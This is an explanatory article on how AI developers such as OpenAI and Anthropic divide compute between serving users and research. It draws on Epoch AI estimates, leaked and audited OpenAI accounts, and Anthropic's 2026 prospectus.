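# How AI developers divide compute between serving users and building more capable systems

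## What compute is used for, and what reinvesting it means

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), in the equivalent number of chips of one standard type, in the electrical power the chips draw, or in the dollars a company pays for them. A developer such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a limited amount of compute in any month, which it divides between answering customers' requests and building its next model. These two uses compete for chips in the short run but support each other over time, because customers' payments help the developer rent more chips.

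How a developer divides its compute affects its profits and how fast its models improve. The division also matters for forecasting takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a small part of economically useful work to doing nearly all of it, because the amount of compute used for research partly determines how fast takeoff happens.

### The uses of a developer's compute

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Serving is inference for people outside the company, and the serving share is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), some paying customers buy by the token, the small unit of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, and others pay a fixed monthly subscription. A subscriber who doubles their use takes up twice the compute but pays no more. Free users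 take up compute and pay nothing, though some later subscribe and some services show them advertising.

Public evidence suggests that serving users takes the smaller part of the compute bill at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, against about $5 billion on research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026.

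Nearly all the rest is R&D compute, which covers everything a developer spends on making models. Its best-known part is the final training run, which produces the released version of a model. Before that, developers run experiments at various scales, use existing models to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model rather than a person), and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out the cost of final runs at three companies. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total R&D compute spending from the documents both companies published for their stock-market listings in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of training the models each company released, with a lag of one quarter because developers pay for a model some months before releasing it. Final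 runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At OpenAI, which spent more than ten times as much, final runs accounted for 9.6% in 2024.

These percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Still, no plausible correction would make final runs more than half of the total at any of the three companies. The size of a final run is therefore a poor guide to research effort. For example, Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

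Developers also run their own models for their own work, which is called internal deployment. Only some of this work, such as debugging training code, helps build more capable models. Drafting the finance department's e-mails does not, and outsiders can rarely tell how much compute goes to each kind. Of these internal uses, research done by AI agents could grow the most. Here, the research share means the fraction of compute that goes to training, experiments and research by AI agents.

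Serving paying customers is the only one of these uses that earns money immediately. Research earns money later, through better models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes scaling compute, both in training runs and in research and development as a whole, as a crucial ingredient in improving AI capabilities.

### Two decisions under one name

People who talk about a lab "reinvesting" its compute often conflate two decisions. One is how to split the compute the lab already has, which determines the research share. The other is how much of its revenue and its investors' money to spend on more chips, data centres and rented capacity, and this spending is the buildout.

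A developer can move much of its capacity from one job to another fairly quickly, but adding capacity is slow. Developers must book much of it years in advance, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) explains. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* points out that where Anthropic cannot cancel a contract, it owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. So a lab that overestimates demand can end up with a high research share that it never planned, because it has more chips than its customers need. A lab that underestimates demand has to take capacity from research or turn customers away.

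Investors can also pay for buildout before sales revenue arrives, and they have done so on a large scale. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in capital by June 2026, according to a passage of its prospectus that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In economics, a reinvestment rate is the share of current resources used to raise future output. For an AI developer, it can mean the share of compute used for research, the share of revenue spent on new computing capacity, or the two combined. A lab that uses 60% of its chips for research and spends all of its revenue on next year's chips has a reinvestment rate of 60% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

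### Why serving is partly investment

Serving users consumes compute today, but like research it also contributes to investment, because the revenue pays for buildout. At Anthropic, a move towards buying chips directly will absorb much of the cash that the company would otherwise generate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

Usage can also supply data. Real requests show a developer where its model fails, and the developer can train on them where the terms of service allow it. Serving a model can also help rivals, who can use it to collect training data of their own. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil it, which means training another model on its answers.

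Research also helps labs serve users, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. Forecasters measure this as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If research doubles that efficiency for inference, a lab can serve the same customers with half the chips. The same Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic attributes part of the fall in its compute costs relative to sales to such gains, though the company gave this explanation in a document meant for investors.

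Serving users counts as investment to the extent that money limits how much compute a developer can add. If a developer can get more chips by paying for them, each extra dollar of sales can buy another dollar's worth. If chips, power or data centres are scarce, or if investors would supply the money anyway, the extra dollar adds little compute, and the compute that earned it might have been more useful in research. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The same list includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of five large cloud and technology companies, which build many of the data centres, would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of that year. A shortage of money could therefore affect developers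 through their suppliers.

### A worked illustration

The lab in this example and its numbers are invented. It rents 100 units of compute for the year at $1 each, earns $3 from each unit it uses to serve users, and uses the remaining units for research. Each year's sales, plus any new money from investors, pay the next year's rent. Staff cost nothing in this example.

If the lab uses 30 of its 100 units to serve users, it takes in $90. Renting 100 units again costs $100, so investors must cover the other $10. If it uses 40 units, it takes in $120, which is enough to rent 120 units next year without investors' money. The lab breaks even when it uses one third of its units to serve users. That share is the rent on a unit divided by what a serving unit earns.

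Suppose the lab keeps to its chosen share for three years, and investors put in just enough to keep the 30% version at 100 units.

| Year | Serving 30%: units rented | Serving 30%: units for research | Serving 40%: units rented | Serving 40%: units for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 120 | 72 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 144 | 86.4 |
| Total | | 210 | | 218.4 |

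With the lower research share, the lab does more research from the second year on, and more in total by the end of the third. Investors can reverse that result by putting in $30 after the first year instead of $10. The version that serves 30% then also grows to 120 units and uses 84 of them for research, against 72 in the version that serves 40%. A lab's research share alone is therefore a poor guide to how much research it will do, which also depends on how fast its total compute is growing and who is paying for it.

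If the lab moves one unit of compute from research to serving, it gives up one unit of research this year and gains three units of compute next year. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a unit is worth to the lab in each of the two years. Economists call this value a shadow price, meaning how much having one more unit of something now would contribute to the final goal. A lab that cared only about the size of its stock next year would serve with all 100 units, take in $300 and triple in size. An optimum like this, which puts everything into one use, is called a corner solution.

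Real labs do not behave like this, partly because the example overstates the return on serving. It assumes the $3 stays fixed however much the lab sells, but a real lab would have to cut prices or accept less eager customers to sell more. It also assumes the $3 stays the same when research stops, although a lab with an ageing model would soon lose business to its rivals. Finally, it assumes the lab can rent any amount of compute at $1, while Anthropic has been paying higher prices for scarce capacity, according to Hindustan Times.

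### What makes the split hard to measure

Most public figures are in dollars, and dollars are not chips. To turn the size of a training run into a cost, Denain and Wu use the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. They take a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, utilisation is lower: they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. On the chip they assume, a run of 10^24 operations at $2 an hour costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and about $11 million at 5%. Experiments also leave chips idle, between runs or after a failed job. So a dollar spent on experiments probably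 buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, and a split in dollars will not match a split in operations.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo to investors, it had about three-quarters as much data-centre power at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives several possible explanations: Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or draw more power for the same work, or the two figures may use different accounting. OpenAI's estimate of a competitor's power may also be biased.

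Power is also an unreliable measure of compute. Epoch AI converts chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing their theoretical peak speeds for 8-bit operations. With the figures it uses, a megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips supplies about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents as a megawatt of H100s. Peak speed is an imperfect measure too, since chips with the same peak can differ in memory and in the connections between them. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed.

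"Inference" can mean only serving users, or it can also cover internal deployment, the generation of synthetic data and much of reinforcement learning, in which the model runs to produce the attempts that the developer scores. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 20% to generate synthetic data, 35% for experiments, and about 20% each for training runs and external deployment. Inference therefore takes about 20% of compute if it means only serving users, but 45 to 50% if it also includes running AI researchers and generating synthetic data.

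Forecasters also draw the line between training and everything else in different places. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40% of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training models that developers release, and 60% to inference and experiments together. The 40% excludes experiments, so it is not a research share. A lab that spends 40 units on serving, 50 on experiments and 10 on final runs has a research share of 60%, but only 10% of its compute would fall into their training category. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs made up under a quarter of R&D compute spending at three companies, so 40% of all compute looks high, at least for those three companies.

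The accounting period can also change the split. Reports on OpenAI's 2024 finances included $1 billion for research compute "amortised" over several years, meaning that the company spread the cost over those years in its books. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Assuming a longer period would have made the research share larger.

Finally, a partner may run the developer's models and bear part of the cost. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models that they did not build. Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute, and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from the products that Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and estimates that this choice could change its compute totals by around 10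 to 25%. The choice also affects the split between serving and research. If a lab uses 40 of its 100 units for serving, and a partner runs the lab's models on another 25 units, the serving share is 40% without the partner's units and 52% with them. The lab may not control those 25 units, so it may not be able to move them to research.

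## OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI does not publish how it divides its compute. Outsiders estimate the split from financial accounts leaked to journalists, figures the company gave investors, and estimates of what its training runs cost. Epoch AI estimates that research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Later leaks make both figures less certain, and research's share may have fallen by less. For 2026, only the planned total for compute spending is public.

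| Year | Total compute spending | R&D compute | Inference for users | Research share | Power capacity at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 0.6 GW |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% | 1.9 GW |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | not public | not public | not public | not public |

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its compute over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that capacity in H100-equivalents grew faster, from about 103,000 to about 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work per watt. So research gained compute even as its share fell. If the dollar shares also applied to the chips OpenAI had at each year's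 end, research had the equivalent of about 285,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 850,000 a year later.

### How Epoch AI estimated 2024

Epoch AI started from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and an amortised research charge, which Epoch AI counted as $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute. Because OpenAI owned almost no AI chips that year, its payments to cloud companies covered nearly all the compute it used.

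The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI compared their figures with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Heavy losses on that revenue are consistent with compute spending of about $6 billion, and $1.8 billion of inference spending would leave a believable margin of about 50%. The comparison makes the figures plausible but does not confirm them, and later leaks suggest that the inference figure was too low.

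Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The total was about $500 million, and the largest run, for GPT-4.5, accounted for most of it. Epoch AI estimated the cost of that run by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The middle of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars.

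The $500 million is about a tenth of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. Even with every input at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, just under a quarter of that spending.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) helps explain where the rest of the money goes. Models are trained in two stages: pre-training on a vast body of text, then post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to reason. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that let a model perform as well with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. But learning to use such methods at a larger scale takes many trial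 runs, so a lab's research spending can rise even as its final runs get cheaper.

If experiments are expensive because nobody yet knows what works, a company that follows the leaders should need fewer of them, and final runs should make up a larger share of its R&D compute. Denain and Wu tested this with their figures for the two Chinese developers. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits the prediction. Z.ai's, 12.3%, is only slightly above OpenAI's 9.6%, and the true share may be lower because Z.ai's R&D figure covers only rented compute, not the hardware it owns. MiniMax's higher share also comes largely from its video models, and the estimate without them has a 90% interval from 6% to 24%, which includes the shares of both other companies. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, the data are not enough to show whether followers experiment less.

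### 2025: estimates and audited accounts

In September 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's own projections to estimate that the company would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, later put the figure at $8.3 billion. They also estimated that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference, based on revenue of about $13.1 billion and a reported margin of one third after inference costs.

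Free users accounted for nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that about $4.5 billion of the total, which was more than $8 billion, went to serving paying users. Research took about half of the 2025 compute bill, and paying users and free users took about a quarter each. Serving paying users cost about 34 cents per dollar of revenue, and serving everyone cost about 67 cents. The difference, which was spent on free users, is closer to an investment in growth than to a cost of making sales.

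In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the figures, which include the amounts OpenAI owed to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier and a large shareholder.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Of which to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
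| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

The research line in these figures includes salaries, shares given to staff and payments for data as well as compute, but the figures still help to test the estimates. Zitron believes that the $10.59 billion of research costs paid to Microsoft is most likely the cost of training models. If so, R&D compute was above the $8.3 billion estimate before counting any other supplier. In *OpenAI, adding it up*, capefearadvisors calculated that Microsoft received only 55% of research spending. Sevilla and colleagues put research staff, data and offices at about $6 billion. Subtracting that from the audited $19.18 billion leaves about $13 billion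 for compute.

If R&D compute was between $10.6 billion and $13 billion and inference was still $8.8 billion, the research share in 2025 would be 55% to 60%. This assumes the research line contains only research, which the other set of leaked figures puts in doubt.

### The leaked figures for Microsoft's cloud

In late 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reported what OpenAI spent on inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to documents he saw, OpenAI spent $3.77 billion in 2024, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of $1.8 billion. The documents showed $5.02 billion for the first half of 2025, compared with a cost of revenue of $2.5 billion in earlier reports, and $8.67 billion for the first nine months. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Zitron wrote that he could not reconcile the figures with earlier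 reporting.

Part of the difference probably comes from free users. A company's cost of revenue normally covers the cost of serving paying customers, while a cloud bill for inference covers all users. Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI counted free users' inference as marketing. OpenAI reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025. Adding that to the $2.5 billion cost of revenue gives $4.5 billion, close to the leaked $5.02 billion.

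The audited accounts complicate this explanation. OpenAI's cost of revenue and its sales and marketing costs at Microsoft totaled $6.6 billion in all of 2025, $2.1 billion less than the leaked inference bill for the first nine months. OpenAI therefore seems to have recorded some of what Microsoft billed as inference under research. The same seems true of 2024, when cost of revenue plus all sales and marketing came to $3.76 billion, almost exactly the leaked inference figure. If those two lines had included all the inference, there would have been almost nothing left for salespeople or advertising.

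The inference in the research line may be research, such as generating synthetic data or running models during reinforcement learning. In that case, the leaked bill overstates what OpenAI spent on serving users, and a research share of 55% to 60% for 2025 still holds. Or OpenAI may have booked some free users' inference as research. Moving $2.1 billion out of the $10.59 billion would leave about $8.5 billion, close to the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues, and the research share would be about half. For 2024, the research share was 74% if inference cost $1.8 billion, but 57% if the whole leaked bill was for serving users.

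Zitron was also puzzled that OpenAI expected to burn only $9 billion of cash in 2025 when inference alone had cost nearly that much by September. The documents he had record costs when they arise, even if no cash is paid, and Microsoft supplied part of the compute as credits. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, cites a person familiar with the accounts who put OpenAI's operating loss at $8 billion, excluding share awards, Microsoft's credits and other non-cash costs. The audited operating loss was $20.9 billion, so non-cash costs came to about $13 billion. Sevilla and colleagues put share awards at $6 billion, which leaves at most about $7 billion for Microsoft's credits.

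Microsoft had other costs that did not appear in OpenAI's accounts. It owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, and it ran OpenAI's models for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Epoch AI thinks this inference was significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's own. Including it would lower the research share.

From Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue in the documents, Zitron calculated that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was at least $2.47 billion, well below the $3.7 billion that the auditors later confirmed. He also doubted that OpenAI would reach $13 billion in 2025, but it did. Although his inference figures do not depend on the revenue calculation, the mismatch shows that the documents did not capture the whole relationship between the two companies.

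### Does a model earn back its research?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns more than it cost to develop, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. If that is right, revenue from serving users covers research costs after a delay. Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on the "GPT-5 bundle", their term for everything OpenAI sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. They revised their figures in March 2026, raising inference costs and lowering marketing costs.

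| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference, for paying and free users | 4.3 |
| Staff who run and support the products | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' inference | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Left over | −0.1 |

They had to estimate every line. OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so they assumed an average of about $1.5 billion. They gave the period a share of the year's inference costs proportional to its revenue, and assumed that 40% of staff pay went to running products, to match the fraction of compute they assigned to inference. They are least sure of the marketing estimate, which they scaled up from a 2024 figure.

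Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or about 30% of revenue. After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a 90% interval from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. A reported agreement to give Microsoft about 20% of revenue would turn that into a loss.

Gross profit excludes research costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff. Against the bundle, they count only the roughly $5 billion spent between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. The bundle's gross profit covered about 40% of that. At $500 million of gross profit a month, covering all of it would have taken ten months, but GPT-5 was the leading product for four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

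Nobody can say exactly which research belongs to which model. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5, and counting them would raise its cost. Some of the work done between April and August will help later models, and excluding it would lower the cost. For the bundle to break even, about three-fifths of that $5 billion would have to belong to later models, and none of the research from before April could count towards GPT-5. If the period is extended to February 2026 to include GPT-5.2, gross profit rises to about $4 billion, but research costs rise to more than $7 billion.

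The audited accounts make the result look worse for OpenAI, since they put research spending at $19.2 billion for the year, while Sevilla and colleagues used a figure of $15 billion. Sevilla and colleagues still do not think the losses mean that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can bring in customers and investors, and its successor may earn far more. However, OpenAI's sales did not cover its research spending in 2025, and investors paid the difference.

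### The plans for 2026 and beyond

In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. The $50 billion is about three times the 2025 total. It is also about 1.4 times the roughly $36 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026, so the expected revenue would not cover compute alone.

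No public filing divides the $50 billion between research and users. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and Altman has since said that the listing will not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The research share can still be roughly estimated. If inference takes two-thirds of revenue, as in 2025, it will cost about $24 billion and leave about 52% of compute spending for research. If OpenAI's margin improves so that inference takes only half of revenue, it will cost $18 billion and leave 64%. Even then, serving users would take a larger share of compute spending than it does at Anthropic. In both cases, OpenAI's R&D compute spending would be at least three times the $8.3 billion estimated for 2025.

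The total may have changed since May. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (1 December 2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, which put cash burn about 80% above an earlier forecast. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Revenue would rise by about $70 billion in 2027 and the burn would fall by only $5 billion, so OpenAI plans to spend nearly all of the extra revenue. The reported figures do not divide that spending between compute and other costs.

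OpenAI's longer-term spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July company presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 at about $856 billion. Stan warns that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. If the whole increase is real, OpenAI would have to spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027, four times its planned spending for 2026. It expects to burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the building.

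### What OpenAI's leaders have said about scarce chips

OpenAI's executives talk more about getting compute than about dividing it. In June 2026 Brockman told a conference audience that "there just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand, and suggested that if the leading labs' models keep improving at a similar pace, the lab with the most compute will win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes an April memo in which OpenAI made a similar case to investors, presenting its early buildout as an advantage over Anthropic. In both cases OpenAI was also defending spending that critics had called excessive and that it needed investors to keep funding.

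According to 财联社, Altman asked everyone at OpenAI in 2025 to concentrate on improving its chatbot, and soon afterwards the company shelved several expensive side projects, including the video generator Sora. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving Sora 2, released in 2025, cost roughly $250 million that year, about 3% of OpenAI's inference bill, and brought in little revenue. Ending Sora would also free the researchers and chips that would have gone into its next version, but OpenAI has not said how many.

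## Anthropic's accounts in its 2026 prospectus

Anthropic has published much more about its compute spending than OpenAI has, because a company must disclose its accounts in a registration statement, or S-1, before it sells shares to the American public. The main part of an S-1 is a prospectus for investors. Anthropic released its S-1 on 26 October 2026, with results up to the end of June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amendment of 2 November that added unaudited third-quarter results. Another amendment, on 10 November, set a price range for the shares, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026).

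In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times as high as a year earlier, but a smaller share of its compute spending went to serving paying customers.

| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
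| Compute and infrastructure minus cost of revenue | $1.31 billion | $6.57 billion | 5 times |
| Revenue per dollar of cost of revenue | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6 times |
| Serving share, at most | 44% | 27% | |

The revenue and spending totals come from Anthropic's filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports those for 2026 to the nearest million. Tom's Hardware estimated the serving shares, and the other rows are calculated from these figures. Compute was just over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, but it accounts for little of the $80.7 billion net loss for the same period. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), $72.4 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose with the value of the company.

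### Where the 27% comes from

The $2.38 billion cost of revenue equals 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill. If cost of revenue were all compute, 27% of compute would have served paying customers. Companies usually include other costs in this line, such as support staff and payment fees, so the true share is probably lower. If those costs made up 15% of the line, the share would be about 23%.

The 27% could instead be too low. OpenAI seems to record some inference for free users as marketing or research, and if Anthropic does the same, the 27% leaves that inference out. But free use would have had to cost Anthropic another $2.1 billion, nearly as much as its whole cost of revenue, for serving to take half of its compute. Most of the compute almost certainly went to other uses.

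The remaining 73% includes internal deployment for other work as well as research, but it is the best available estimate of the research share. It is higher than the 49% to 60% estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

An independent estimate by Epoch AI, drawing on a report in The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion. The company's total compute and infrastructure bill for the year was $7.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Training therefore took 56%, the same share that was left after cost of revenue in the prospectus's figures for the first half of 2025. The match may be partly luck, since the $4.1 billion may be based on a different definition of training, but it suggests that most of the rise from 56% to 73% happened in 2026.

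### How the share fell while sales grew

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while its cost of revenue rose to 2.3 times its earlier level, so each dollar of that cost brought in six times as much revenue as before. Higher prices for the same models probably don't explain the change. Anthropic has lowered prices as it released new versions, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

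Efficiency explains part of the change, as Anthropic has told investors. A growing customer base probably helped too, since a lab with few customers must keep extra chips for busy hours, and those chips sit idle the rest of the day. Limits on heavy subscribers and a smaller default model also raise the revenue from each chip. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic began giving users Claude Sonnet by default. The public figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

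Anthropic also started from a low base. Its cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. OpenAI spent about 34 cents per dollar of sales on serving paying users in 2025. Anthropic cannot repeat a gain of that size many times. Once revenue per dollar of serving cost stops rising, serving compute will grow in proportion to sales, and its share of total compute will rise unless the total grows as fast.

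Anthropic's use of its extra compute explains the rest. Its compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years, and only about a fifth of that increase went into cost of revenue.

### Did research crowd out customers?

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", meaning that customers wanted more than it could supply. A company selling shares has a reason to overstate demand, but Anthropic also limited subscribers' usage and later paid extra for chips at short notice, which fits the claim. According to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, chief executive Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that the company could grow 80-fold that year and that growth had greatly increased its need for compute.

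If customers couldn't get enough compute, research may have been part of the reason. Had Anthropic moved a tenth of its other compute, worth about $0.66 billion, to customers, it would have added $4.5 billion to revenue at the average return of $6.84 per dollar, an increase of more than a quarter. The real gain would have been smaller, because many of the people who ran into limits paid a fixed monthly fee, and serving them more would have earned nothing extra at first. Customers who pay by the token would have brought in more, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of their demand it turned away.

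Alternatively, the company may have ordered too few chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it would have ordered the long-term capacity it used in early 2026. Its sales in the first half of 2025 were only $1.16 billion. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), finance chief Krishna Rao said small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. For example, a business growing 10% a month becomes 5.6 times as large in 18 months, while one growing 15% becomes 12.4 times as large. A company that orders for the faster rate and gets the slower one may owe more than it can pay.

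Amodei preferred to err on the side of caution. In December 2025 he accused unnamed rivals of taking too much risk, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than other companies. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that this caution was likely to hurt Anthropic. Investors rewarded it at the time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. Suppliers also limited Anthropic's compute. According to the draft prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor and would not supply all the capacity it wanted, as Asianet Newsable reports from The Wall Street Journal.

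Old orders explain why Anthropic had too few chips, but not why paying customers got only about a quarter of them. Anthropic calls its compute a "single, shared resource" in the prospectus, and a company that put customers first would have given them a larger share as demand outran supply. Their share fell instead, so Anthropic must have accepted some unmet demand to protect research. That can make commercial sense. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it could fail to train competitive models or serve its customers properly if it cannot get enough compute or directs it badly, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that using Claude to speed up AI research is the core of the business plan.

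### The third quarter of 2026

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September, more than in the first half of the year. About $5.0 billion of that was for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company could therefore add capacity in much less than 12 months if it was willing to pay more. It chose to pay that premium rather than take all the chips it needed from research, which suggests it valued research compute at more than the long-term rental price.

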